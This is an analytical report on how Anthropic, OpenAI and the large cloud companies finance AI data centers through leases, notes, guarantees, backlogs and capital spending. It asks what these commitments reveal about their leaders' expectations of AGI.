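Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic pays rent by giving Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later, so the money never reaches Anthropic as cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. At 9%, $10 billion of rent paid this way grows to $15.6 billion in five years unless Anthropic repays it or the notes convert into shares.

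Other investors finance chips through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own particular assets and borrow against them. One such vehicle, AI XPV Platform, took on the $34.5 billion of TPU debt that Epoch AI traced. Senior lenders provide $30 billion of that and are repaid from any money the vehicle recovers before the junior lenders, who provide the other $4.5 billion. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom covers the senior lenders' remaining losses up to a reported $29 billion, but not the junior lenders' losses.

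Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while the vehicle owed the full $34.5 billion, and the chips then sold for $15 billion. The senior lenders would be repaid in full, with $15 billion from the sale and another $15 billion from Broadcom, but the junior lenders would lose everything. The senior lenders would lose money only if the chips sold for less than $1 billion. A real default would probably involve less debt, because the vehicle borrows in stages as the chips arrive and repays the loans from Anthropic's rent.

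A senior lender is therefore betting mainly on Broadcom, even though the project is reported as a bet on Anthropic. The junior lenders' interest rate is better evidence about Anthropic. They charge 8.5%, against 5.75% on most of the senior debt. If they would lose everything in a default, the extra 2.75 points would compensate for about a 3% chance of default each year, or 13% over five years. If they would recover half their money, it would compensate for a 25% chance over five years. Part of the extra interest pays them for bearing risk at all, so their own estimates of the chance of default are probably lower.

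Semafor reported that some lenders turned down the junior debt because Anthropic hadn't shown them its finances in detail. Even so, in October banks announced a $63 billion financing for another vehicle that will lease Broadcom hardware to Anthropic, with first deliveries in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic* (2026). Adding such loans to Anthropic's own obligations would count the same rent twice.

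Broadcom's guarantee is also hard to interpret as a forecast. Broadcom sells more hardware if Anthropic can finance it, so it might accept some risk of loss even if it expected only moderate growth in AI. Google supports Fluidstack's rent at the sites being built for Anthropic. Its motives are even more mixed because it sells the chips and owns part of Anthropic, as Cape Fear Advisors observe in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

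These arrangements make long-term commitments cost Anthropic's owners less than the face value suggests. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If AI fell so far short of expectations that Anthropic went bankrupt, landlords, lenders and guarantors would bear most of the unpaid rent. A leader who expected the company either to succeed enormously or to fail could therefore sign a 20-year lease without believing that demand would last 20 years.

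Suppliers' money is least dependable when Anthropic would need it most. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but can defer funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon will provide an additional $15 billion only as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. If Anthropic defaulted, much of the rent under its chip lease could become due immediately, and its use of Broadcom's loan could be restricted. Anthropic therefore needs its own reserves to follow the cautious policy Amodei described. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the $70.7 billion due over the following year.

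### What the payment dates show

Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the first year. Almost all of the remaining $449.3 billion falls between 2031 and 2045. About half the total comes after 2030, which might suggest that Anthropic's leaders expect demand to arrive late.

Anthropic's scheduled payments are much larger per year before 2031 than after. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, it owes $380.9 billion over 39 months, or about $117 billion a year. At Amodei's $10–15 billion per gigawatt, that would rent 8 to 12 gigawatts. From 2031 to 2045, the average falls to about $30 billion a year. The payments in this later period make up about half of the total only because they cover 15 years. If they were spread evenly over those years and discounted at 9%, the interest rate on Broadcom's notes, they would make up only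 about a third of the schedule's present value.

The decline after 2030 doesn't mean Anthropic expects to need less computing then. Chip leases last about five years, while some agreements for buildings and power last 20, so the chip obligations end first. Anthropic will have to sign new contracts if it wants to keep those buildings full of chips. It usually arranges computing 12 to 18 months before using it, so it hasn't placed most of its orders for the 2030s yet.

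A leader who expected AGI in 2028 could easily have signed this schedule. The owner of a new power plant or data center often needs a tenant for decades to get a loan, so a company that wants capacity in 2028 may have to promise rent into the 2040s. If ordinary AI products were likely to keep the buildings busy, a leader who expected AGI in 2045 could have signed it too. Neither would need extraordinary growth to make the payments, since $117 billion a year is about 1.7 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, before its other costs.

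Start dates are better evidence of urgency than end dates. The leases that Anthropic had signed by June all begin between 2026 and 2028, so it wants the space soon. But a company without enough computers to serve its customers would want the space soon whatever it thought about AGI.

The most revealing evidence would be the terms Anthropic turned down. If a landlord had offered a five-year lease at a high rent and a 20-year lease at a lower one, the choice would show how much Anthropic was willing to pay for the option to leave early. Its leaders would accept the higher rent if they feared a slump in demand, but not if they were sure demand would last. Outsiders can't make that comparison yet, because the contracts Anthropic filed do not include rejected offers and Anthropic blacked out many of the prices.

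## OpenAI and Stargate

In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate at the White House with three other backers: the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. The new company was to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The backers still had to find most of the money. The Information reported that week that OpenAI and SoftBank each planned to contribute $19 billion, together less than 8% of the total. Construction of Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, was already underway, having started in 2024.

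The $500 billion was therefore a press announcement, the weakest kind of promise. Stargate has since become a label for much of OpenAI's building program. It covers a large contract with Oracle, for example, and OpenAI (2026) also applied it to a January 2026 deal in which OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, a data center developer that SoftBank controls. Outsiders have to look at OpenAI's agreements with individual suppliers to find out what it must pay.

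### The agreements of 2025

OpenAI announced most of its large agreements between July and November 2025. AMD and Broadcom gave no total price, so the table uses estimates by the investor Tunguz.

| Supplier | Computing | Dollars | Dates | Legal status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 4.5 GW | $300 billion, as reported | About five years from 2027 | Signed cloud contract |
| Microsoft | Not stated | $250 billion | Not stated | Signed commitment to buy cloud services |
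| Amazon | Not stated in gigawatts | $38 billion | Seven years, with all the capacity due by the end of 2026 | Signed cloud contract |
| Nvidia | At least 10 GW | Up to $100 billion, paid by Nvidia to OpenAI | First gigawatt in late 2026 | Letter of intent |
| AMD | 6 GW | About $90 billion | First gigawatt in late 2026 | Signed agreement that rewards OpenAI with AMD shares as it buys |
| Broadcom | 10 GW | About $350 billion | Late 2026 to the end of 2029 | Term sheet |

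The reported $300 billion price of the Oracle contract is plausible. Spread over five years and 4.5 gigawatts, it comes to $13.3 billion per gigawatt a year, within Amodei's range of $10–15 billion. Oracle's backlog also rose by $317 billion in the quarter when it signed the contract.

The Nvidia agreement was much weaker. Nvidia might invest the $100 billion in OpenAI as the chips were installed, but neither side had to go ahead. Nvidia still listed the ten-gigawatt partnership among the highlights of its November 2025 results, which GamesBeat reprinted. By February 2026, Nvidia was finalizing a $30 billion investment, according to The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026).

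Tunguz added these six amounts to a $22 billion contract with CoreWeave and got a total of $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035. About $610 billion of that is signed cloud contracts. The other $540 billion includes a term sheet, an agreement whose binding minimum isn't public, and $100 billion that OpenAI would have had to receive from Nvidia before spending it.

### How $1.4 trillion became $750 billion

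Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a larger total in October 2025, when he said that OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts at a cost of about $1.4 trillion. In November, he said the commitments covered eight years. He didn't publish a breakdown, but the gigawatts in the table add up to 30.5, so he was probably counting the same deals. His figure works out to $47 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion to build one. The $1.4 trillion looks like the cost of building everything OpenAI had announced, including the parts it could still drop.

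The later figures came from people familiar with OpenAI's projections.

| When reported | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | More than $150 billion | 2025 through 2030 |
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Eight years |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Through 2030 |
| July 2026 | About $750 billion | Through 2030 |

The fall from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion overstates the cut in OpenAI's planned spending through 2030, because Altman's $1.4 trillion covered eight years, to about 2033. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* (2026) treats the whole fall as a cut through 2030. Tunguz's guess at a yearly schedule gives a rough idea of how much of the $1.4 trillion was due by then. He has OpenAI spending $6 billion in 2025, $173 billion in 2029 and $295 billion in 2030, and his growth rates imply about $50 billion in 2027 and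 $112 billion in 2028. Whatever he assumed for 2026, 56% to 60% of his total falls by the end of 2030. The same share of Altman's $1.4 trillion would be around $800 billion. On that basis, the February target of $600 billion was a cut of about a quarter, and the July increase reversed most of it.

The February figure was higher than what OpenAI had told investors. Fortune (2025) reported the September projection of just over $150 billion for computing through 2030, a quarter of the February figure, though the two may not count the same costs. OpenAI had also just beaten its 2025 revenue target, so disappointing demand is unlikely to explain a lower total. A more likely reason is that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed a number investors would believe.

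OpenAI's leaders also disagree about how much to spend. OODA Loop (2026) reports that computing costs have caused tension between Altman and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, and attributes the July increase to new agreements with cloud providers. OpenAI's total could therefore change because Altman or Friar won an argument about risk, even if neither changed their mind about when AGI will arrive.

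During the same period, OpenAI relied less on Stargate and more on computing from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and others. Leasing spares it most of the construction cost, which matters because it spends more than it earns. But in July it announced its first data center as lead developer and designer, as Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026) reported. The project, called Camellia, is in Georgia. OpenAI committed $20 billion to it and contracted with the local utility for 3.2 gigawatts of power between 2028 and 2032, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI raises its projected compute spending to $750B through 2030* (2026). At Epoch AI's 2025 prices, the land, buildings and electrical gear for a site that size would cost about $34 billion, and the chips much more, so the $20 billion is only a first installment.

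### The Ohio lease

In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease on a much larger campus that SB Energy plans to build in Pike County, Ohio. The campus would have about 8 gigawatts of computing equipment and need around 10 gigawatts of power in total. The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028, and construction should run through 2032.

A signed lease that has not yet begun is usually a fairly firm commitment, but several terms weaken this one. OpenAI pays rent only as SB Energy finishes the buildings. It also signed 17 separate leases instead of one, as 李 (2026) reported in *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*, so if SB Energy builds only two of the 17 buildings, OpenAI will owe rent on only those two.

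The rent also covers the cheaper part of the project. SB Energy estimates that its data center leases will bring in $430 billion, nearly all of it from OpenAI's sites in Ohio and Texas. If those leases all last 20 years, the rent is about $2.4 billion per gigawatt a year, far below Amodei's figure of $10–15 billion for working computers. The difference is mostly the cost of chips, which SB Energy's customers supply themselves, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026). Nvidia expects to sell $150–200 billion of hardware for each generation of chips in the first 4.25 gigawatts alone. OpenAI has therefore secured a site and left the larger spending on chips for later, as in the earlier example of building the site first.

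SB Energy may not deliver on time. Its September filing for a stock-market listing showed that it had never operated a data center, and that the gas plant meant to power most of the Ohio campus had neither financing nor a construction contract (Latitude Media, 2026). By November 19, SB Energy hadn't started building the campus. Pike County (2026) had published draft terms for an agreement with the company the day before and asked residents to comment before signing.

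### Why Nvidia's guarantee shrank

OpenAI has no credit rating strong enough to support borrowing on this scale, so SB Energy's lenders wanted someone else to cover the risk that OpenAI would stop paying. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee about $250 billion. On August 14, the Journal reported that the figure had fallen to less than $120 billion. Three days later, Nvidia signed a guarantee for at most $105 billion (Hong 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*).

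If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy first has to look for another tenant at the same rent and then try to sell. Nvidia covers only the remaining shortfall, and OpenAI has to reimburse it, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*. Nvidia's guarantee applies only to finished buildings and lapses if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating or ends a lease on its own terms. The last condition implies that the leases let OpenAI leave in some circumstances, but outsiders don't know what leaving would cost.

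Roughly four-fifths of the cut came from covering less of the campus. The July plan covered the whole 8-gigawatt site, while the signed guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts. At the July plan's rate per gigawatt, that capacity would have needed a guarantee of about $133 billion. Nvidia can extend its guarantee to the rest of the site later. If it doesn't, OpenAI has to find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026).

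In Patrizio's (2026) *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, the analyst Alan Howard argues that Nvidia cut the guarantee because it had taken on more risk than its investors would accept. Nvidia's shares had fallen 4–5% on the July report, which supports that explanation. Patrizio adds that Nvidia might doubt OpenAI's finances or expect a slowdown. Even then, the cut would reflect Nvidia's view of OpenAI's credit and would be little evidence of when OpenAI expects AGI. OpenAI still leased all 8 gigawatts after the guarantee was reduced.

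### The elections and the plan for 2027

On November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning to limit data center construction, and voters passed dozens of local measures against such projects (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). Candidates who favored restrictions won in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, where OpenAI has its largest projects.

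OpenAI's executives met the next day to discuss whether to revise the computing capacity they expected for 2027. They had not decided to cut, delay or cancel anything, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal's account. On November 5, OpenAI promised to pay the full energy costs of its sites, reduce their power use when the grid is strained and stop asking local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Nvidia responded by turning toward small existing buildings that it could refit, according to Hess's *US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies* (2026).

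Friar then told CNBC on November 6 that the expansion would continue and that OpenAI had to keep investing to meet customer demand, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). Ten days later, OpenAI contracted with the cloud company TensorWave for 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). As of early December, OpenAI has announced no reduction for 2027, and the latest reported projection is still $750 billion through 2030.

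The elections would explain a cut in OpenAI's planned capacity for 2029 better than a cut for 2027. Data centers take 12 to 18 months to build, so most sites that will open in 2027 were already under construction when people voted. New restrictions could delay a power connection or stop work on a later phase. But if OpenAI lowers its 2027 figure by several gigawatts and blames the elections, observers should check whether any sites lost their permits.

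### What would arrive by March 2028

In October 2025, along with the $1.4 trillion figure, Altman announced two research goals. The first was to have an AI system by September 2026 that could do the work of a research intern, using hundreds of thousands of chips. The second was to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He warned that OpenAI might completely fail to reach these goals. An automated AI researcher wouldn't necessarily be AGI, but it could bring AGI much sooner by speeding up research.

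The Ohio campus can contribute little to the March 2028 goal. Even if SB Energy opens the first 800 megawatts early that year, the other 90% of the campus will come later. Georgia's first capacity is also due in 2028 at the earliest. OpenAI could work toward the goal with Amazon's computing, the first year or so of the Oracle contract, whatever Microsoft has delivered, the first gigawatts of AMD and Broadcom chips, and SB Energy's smaller sites in Texas, where about 800 megawatts is under construction.

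In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, NVIDIA expects about 1.5 million chips to fit in 4.25 gigawatts, or roughly 350,000 per gigawatt. At that rate, running the research intern on hundreds of thousands of chips would take about one gigawatt. The full researcher might need several times as much, and OpenAI also has customers to serve, but neither goal obviously depends on a campus that will mostly open after March 2028.

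If OpenAI meets its goal on time, the later capacity could still be very valuable, because the company would want to run many copies of its automated researcher. If progress is slower, the Ohio campus could train the system that eventually meets the goal. If the research stalls, the campus will pay for itself only if customers keep buying ordinary AI products into the late 2040s. OpenAI gave both training and product demand as reasons for the lease. A leader with either a short or a long timeline could have signed it, so it is weak evidence of Altman's own timeline.

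Orders for 2027 are more informative. A company that seriously expects an automated researcher in March 2028 needs computing for experiments in the year before, and should be willing to pay extra to get it. Losing a gigawatt in 2027 would hurt it much more than losing one in 2031. A large voluntary cut to 2027 capacity would therefore be stronger evidence that OpenAI doesn't expect to meet its stated goal than anything that has happened in Ohio.

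### Changed beliefs or changed constraints

The reductions so far mostly reflect constraints. Nvidia's investors limited the guarantee. In Britain, OpenAI paused a Stargate project because of regulation and energy costs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI in Talks to Lease Giant Ohio Data Center* (2026). The fall from $1.4 trillion is partly due to counting different years. If OpenAI's leaders had come to expect AGI much later, they probably would not have raised their projection by $150 billion five months afterward. The February target is the most ambiguous case. The leaders may have lost some confidence, or they may have wanted cleaner accounts before a share sale, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

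None of this confirms a short timeline either. OpenAI's customers want more computing now, and that alone could explain the July increase and the TensorWave contract.

An observer could separate the two explanations by watching what OpenAI does when it loses a site. If permits or power are the problem, it will probably look for replacements in other states or abroad and pay more for existing computers, since it will be bidding against others for the remaining capacity. If its leaders expect slower progress, they will probably let total capacity fall.

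OpenAI's chip orders for Ohio will be another test of its leaders' expectations. Chips for the first 800 megawatts have to be on order by about 2027. If SB Energy has the buildings and power ready on schedule, lenders are willing, and OpenAI still leaves the space empty or sublets it, then finance, permits and power can't be the reason. Its leaders would have become less confident about demand, the pace of research or their own share of the market, and an outsider would need the company's internal forecasts to tell which. A prospectus would disclose minimum payments and cancellation rights, which would show how much OpenAI had to pay for the freedom to change its plans.

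## What the large cloud companies spend and how they explain it

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from companies that were large and profitable before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which builds mainly for its own products, have raised their combined capital spending almost fivefold since then. Oracle spends much less, but its spending has grown even faster.

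The table gives each company's spending in billions of dollars. The figures through 2025 come from company reports. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the 2026 forecasts from the companies' October earnings calls.

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Four together | Oracle (year to May) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 28 | 32 | 156 | 5 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 41 | 28 | 154 | 9 |
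| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 76 | 39 | 250 | 7 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 118 | 72 | 413 | 21 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 220 | 195–205 | 170 | 135–145 | 720–740 | About 50, as forecast in December 2025 |

The four companies' total spending barely changed in 2023, then grew by 62% in 2024 and 65% in 2025. The midpoint of the 2026 forecasts is 77% above the 2025 total.

The October guidance for 2027 that Fitzgerald quotes includes no dollar figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. The dollar figures in the press are outsiders' forecasts for different groups of companies. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion. The credit-rating firm S&P expects more than $1.3 trillion from six companies, the four plus Oracle and SpaceX, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). The research firm TrendForce expects more than $1.5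 trillion from nine, including four in China, as Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports. If the four did spend $1 trillion, their spending would grow 37%, down from 77% the year before.

### Fiscal years, leases and prices

Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so a total for "2025" can mix spending from three periods. Wachter and Wachter's total of $381 billion for the five companies does this. Replacing Microsoft's $118 billion in the table with $65 billion, the cash it spent on property and equipment in the year to June 2025, gives the same total. The $118 billion covers the calendar year and includes finance leases, which accountants treat as purchases on credit.

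Comparisons over time can also mislead if only one of the figures includes leases. Counting leases, Microsoft's spending rose about 3.4-fold, from about $56 billion in fiscal 2024 to $190 billion in calendar 2026. 智远同学 (2026), in *微软，开始收租了*, calculates a sixfold rise in three years by starting from $32 billion, which excludes leases.

The companies also count leases differently. Amazon's $220 billion covers only cash spending. Meta adds the principal it repays on finance leases, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Microsoft includes finance leases but leaves out operating leases, which accountants treat as ordinary rent.

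Microsoft changed where it draws that line in July 2026. Under American accounting rules, a lease is a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, which companies usually take to mean 75% or more. Microsoft had assumed that its data centers last 15 years, so a lease of 12 years or more qualified. It now assumes 25 years, so a lease has to run for almost 19 years to qualify. A new 15-year lease that would have counted as capital spending in June may therefore not count in July, even though the building and the rent are the same.

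*微软下调全年资本支出预期，投资Anthropic获益32亿美元* (陆, 2026) reported that the change cut Microsoft's capital spending forecast for 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said its investment plans were otherwise the same. In October, it cut the forecast again, to $170 billion, because suppliers were delivering capacity late. The $20 billion drop is therefore not evidence that Microsoft lost confidence in AI. Its signed leases that had not yet begun, which do not count as capital spending, rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

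Higher prices also raise spending without adding any computers. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, attributed about $25 billion, or 13%, of the original $190 billion forecast to more expensive memory and other components, according to 智远同学.

### The reasons executives give

Executives defend this spending to investors every quarter. One of their arguments is that customers have already signed for the capacity. In July 2026, Hood told an analyst worried about overbuilding that "a lot of this obviously, is also being sold in newer contracts." Signed contracts are a good reason to build, but their size depends on the customers' own judgment of how much computing to sign for.

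Executives also point to a shortage. "Customer demand continues to exceed available capacity," Hood said on the same call. She added that when engineers got more out of existing machines, Microsoft sold the extra capacity within the quarter. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that she was still describing a shortage in October. A shortage is a good reason to buy computers for next year but a much weaker reason to sign contracts for the 2030s.

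The third argument, as Alphabet's chief executive Sundar Pichai put it on the company's July 2024 earnings call, is that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing." In the newsvendor problem, this means that the profit missed on each unit of unmet demand (r − c) is large compared with the loss on each unsold unit (c − s). Alphabet loses little on computers that no cloud customer wants, because it can use them for its own search and video businesses, so it should order more than its median forecast of demand. Anthropic has no such fallback and orders less than its median. Alphabet could therefore spend many times more than Anthropic even if it expected slower progress in AI.

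Pichai's argument also doesn't establish how much to build, since it applies both to the about $13 billion a quarter Alphabet was spending when he made it and to the $51.4 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026.

The American cloud companies usually make the last argument, about what AI will be able to do, in terms of sales. In October 2026, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said its cloud business, AWS, could "be a trillion-dollar revenue business in the next five to 10 years." AWS had revenue of about $129 billion in 2025. Reaching $1 trillion by 2031 would take growth of 41% a year. Reaching it by 2036 would take only 20% a year, which is how fast AWS grew in 2025, so the slow end of Jassy's range does not require AGI.

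Executives rarely mention AGI on these calls. Fitzgerald, who counts each company's uses of "superintelligence", found none in Amazon's or Alphabet's October 2026 calls. On Microsoft's July call, Hood and chief executive Satya Nadella talked at length about AI agents, office software and efficiency but did not mention AGI.

This silence is only weak evidence that executives don't expect AGI, because talking about it could hurt their company's share price. Kahn (2025) reported in *AI bubble talk grips the market. The C-suite?* that in October 2025 Meta's shares fell 9% before the market opened, after it announced higher spending in pursuit of superintelligence, while Alphabet's rose on strong sales. Suppose 95% of executives who don't expect AGI soon would leave it out of an earnings call, and 70% of those who do expect it would also leave it out. An observer who initially thought an executive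 had a 50% chance of expecting AGI soon should lower that to only 42% if the executive doesn't mention it.

### How much of the backlog comes from OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft's backlog of contracted commercial revenue was $368 billion in June 2025, according to its *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*, and grew 84% to $678 billion a year later. Most of that increase came from OpenAI. Hood said in July 2026 that the backlog had grown only 25% without OpenAI, which means OpenAI accounted for at least about $218 billion of the $678 billion.

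If OpenAI had owed Microsoft nothing in June 2025, the other customers' $368 billion would have grown by 25% to $460 billion, leaving OpenAI with the remaining $218 billion of the 2026 backlog, or 32%. If OpenAI already owed something in 2025, the other customers started from a lower base and OpenAI's share in 2026 was higher. Either way, OpenAI accounted for at least 70% of the year's increase, which is consistent with its $250 billion commitment in 2025. If the June 2026 backlog already included all of Anthropic's $44.9 billion minimum spending with Microsoft, the two developers' combined share would be at least 39%.

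The developers matter much less to Microsoft's current sales. Nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from other customers, who also accounted for all of the growth in its backlog between March and June. The backlog has stayed flat since then, at $677 billion in September, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. Demand from these other customers is probably large enough to keep existing data centers busy, but the case for building much more depends more heavily on OpenAI.

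Oracle depends on OpenAI more than Microsoft does. Its backlog jumped to $455 billion in the quarter when it signed OpenAI's reported $300 billion contract, which made up about two-thirds of the total. Oracle's spending is therefore mostly a bet that OpenAI will be able to pay, and gives little evidence of when Oracle's leaders expect AGI.

Amazon and Alphabet have a similar exposure to Anthropic. At the end of 2025, Amazon's cloud backlog was $244 billion and Alphabet's was $240 billion. Anthropic's minimum spending commitments, disclosed in its November 2026 prospectus, equal 45% of Amazon's backlog and 51% of Alphabet's. Both backlogs have grown since the end of 2025, so Anthropic's current share is probably smaller, but a single customer now supports a substantial part of both companies' plans.

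Cloud companies report AI developers' contracts to investors as demand, so treating OpenAI's contract and Microsoft's data centers as separate signs of confidence in AI may count the same belief twice. Nadella or Jassy can build data centers for the developers without sharing their timelines for transformative AI, as long as the developers pay.

### Alphabet and Amazon beside their leaders' views

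Alphabet and Amazon will spend similar amounts in 2026, but their leaders talk about AGI very differently. Demis Hassabis, who runs Alphabet's research lab Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He uses a demanding definition of AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human. Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman in June 2025 that AGI probably wouldn't quite arrive by 2030, though he expected dramatic progress before then. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy calls AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, but he usually forecasts revenue rather than AGI.

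Alphabet's spending is growing faster than Amazon's, by about 120% in 2026 compared with 67%, as we would expect if spending closely followed these views. But Google's cloud revenue also more than doubled in the third quarter, according to Chittum, and sales growth like that would lead almost any company to build more. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributed the previous quarter's 82% growth in cloud revenue to strong demand for AI infrastructure and services.

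Alphabet's long-term commitments reveal more about its expectations than its annual spending does. In September 2026 it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases not yet begun and other obligations. The total is more than five years of capital spending at the 2026 rate. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google would cover only 11% of that total, so Alphabet must be counting on much more demand from other customers or its own products. Not all of the money is for computers that Alphabet will keep, since the commitments also include energy and inventory, and some of the inventory is presumably for the TPU systems that Alphabet now sells.

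Annual spending is easier to adjust. Alphabet spent 65% of its infrastructure money on servers and networking equipment in the third quarter, and Microsoft spends about two-thirds of its own on chips. Hood said that if demand changed, Microsoft could slow its chip purchases, which have short lead times, and delay construction. A record year of spending on chips is therefore evidence of what executives expect over the next year or two, but it is compatible with almost any view about 2030.

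Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, gave another reason why its leaders might not expect AGI to bring in revenue immediately. At a conference in October 2025, she said that large companies were adopting AI much more slowly than it was advancing because they have to redesign their internal processes to benefit from it. Amodei gives the same reason for not buying more computing, but Alphabet can be less cautious because a year of unused servers would not bankrupt it.

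### Alibaba's plan for superintelligence

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of China's Alibaba, has tied his company's spending to advanced AI much more openly. In February 2025, Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu told investors that the company's primary goal was AGI. At its Apsara conference that September, he said that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate aim was artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. He said Alibaba would add to the 380 billion yuan to prepare for it. The company's Hong Kong shares rose about 9% that day, so investors don't always react badly to such statements.

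The plan was modest by American standards, at about $18 billion a year, a twelfth of what Amazon will spend in 2026. Wu also said that Alibaba's data centers would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, or growth of 26% a year. Microsoft said in July 2026, without mentioning AGI, that it was on track to double its capacity in two years, or growth of 41% a year.

Wu may still believe what he said. Better chips will give Alibaba more computing from each unit of energy, and American export controls limit which chips it can buy. But Alibaba's leaders mention superintelligence far more often than Amazon's do, even though Amazon spends far more.

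### How much cash is at risk

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after paying for capital investment. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter, it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Amazon's was −$42.4 billion over the full year. Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion for the quarter, partly because of a European fine and the cost of stocking TPU systems for sale.

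S&P expects the six companies it covers to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027. It sees 2028 as the likely turning point, with revenue growing faster and capital spending growing more slowly, but doesn't expect cash flow to recover until 2029. These forecasts depend on companies finding uses for AI that bring in revenue, which could happen with or without AGI.

Negative cash flow makes the spending a more costly signal than it was in 2023, when the companies could pay for everything out of current income. Their leaders are now giving up cash they could have returned to shareholders, and some are also borrowing. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its October results and Alphabet's almost 13%, although slower growth in Google's search business also worried Alphabet's investors. Jassy responded that Amazon could fund its plan, and he is probably right, because its retail,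 advertising and cloud income can sustain it through several years of disappointing demand for AI.

Oracle has less room for error. It forecast about $50 billion of capital spending and $67 billion of revenue for the year to May 2026, and in one quarter of that year it spent about $10 billion more than its operations brought in. If OpenAI cut its orders, Oracle would have to find other customers while still paying its lenders.

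## Microsoft and Meta: doubt and haste compared

In late 2024 and early 2025, Microsoft gave up several data center sites, and competitors including Meta took over some of them. The two companies faced the same chip prices, interest rates and waits for power, but only Meta decided it needed the capacity. Their chief executives also disagreed publicly about AI, with Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissing claims of AGI milestones as hype while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was hiring researchers to build superintelligence. If beliefs about AI have much effect on spending, the effect should be visible in a comparison of these two companies.

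### The leases Microsoft dropped

On February 21, 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen told clients that Microsoft had canceled U.S. leases for "a couple of hundred" megawatts with at least two landlords. According to Gizmodo, they also found that Microsoft was turning fewer statements of qualification, the documents that precede a lease, into signed leases. Vlastelica and Purnell (2025) reported in *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* that Microsoft had also moved much of its planned foreign spending to the United States, which TD Cowen took as a sign of a "material slowdown in international leasing."

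A few hundred megawatts is a small amount for a company of Microsoft's size, but the estimate soon grew. Reuters' *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* reported on March 26 that, by TD Cowen's count, Microsoft had abandoned projects totaling 2 gigawatts in six months. TD Cowen thought Microsoft had more capacity coming than its demand forecast required. In April, Microsoft confirmed that it was slowing or pausing some early projects, including a $1 billion plan for three sites in Licking County, Ohio.

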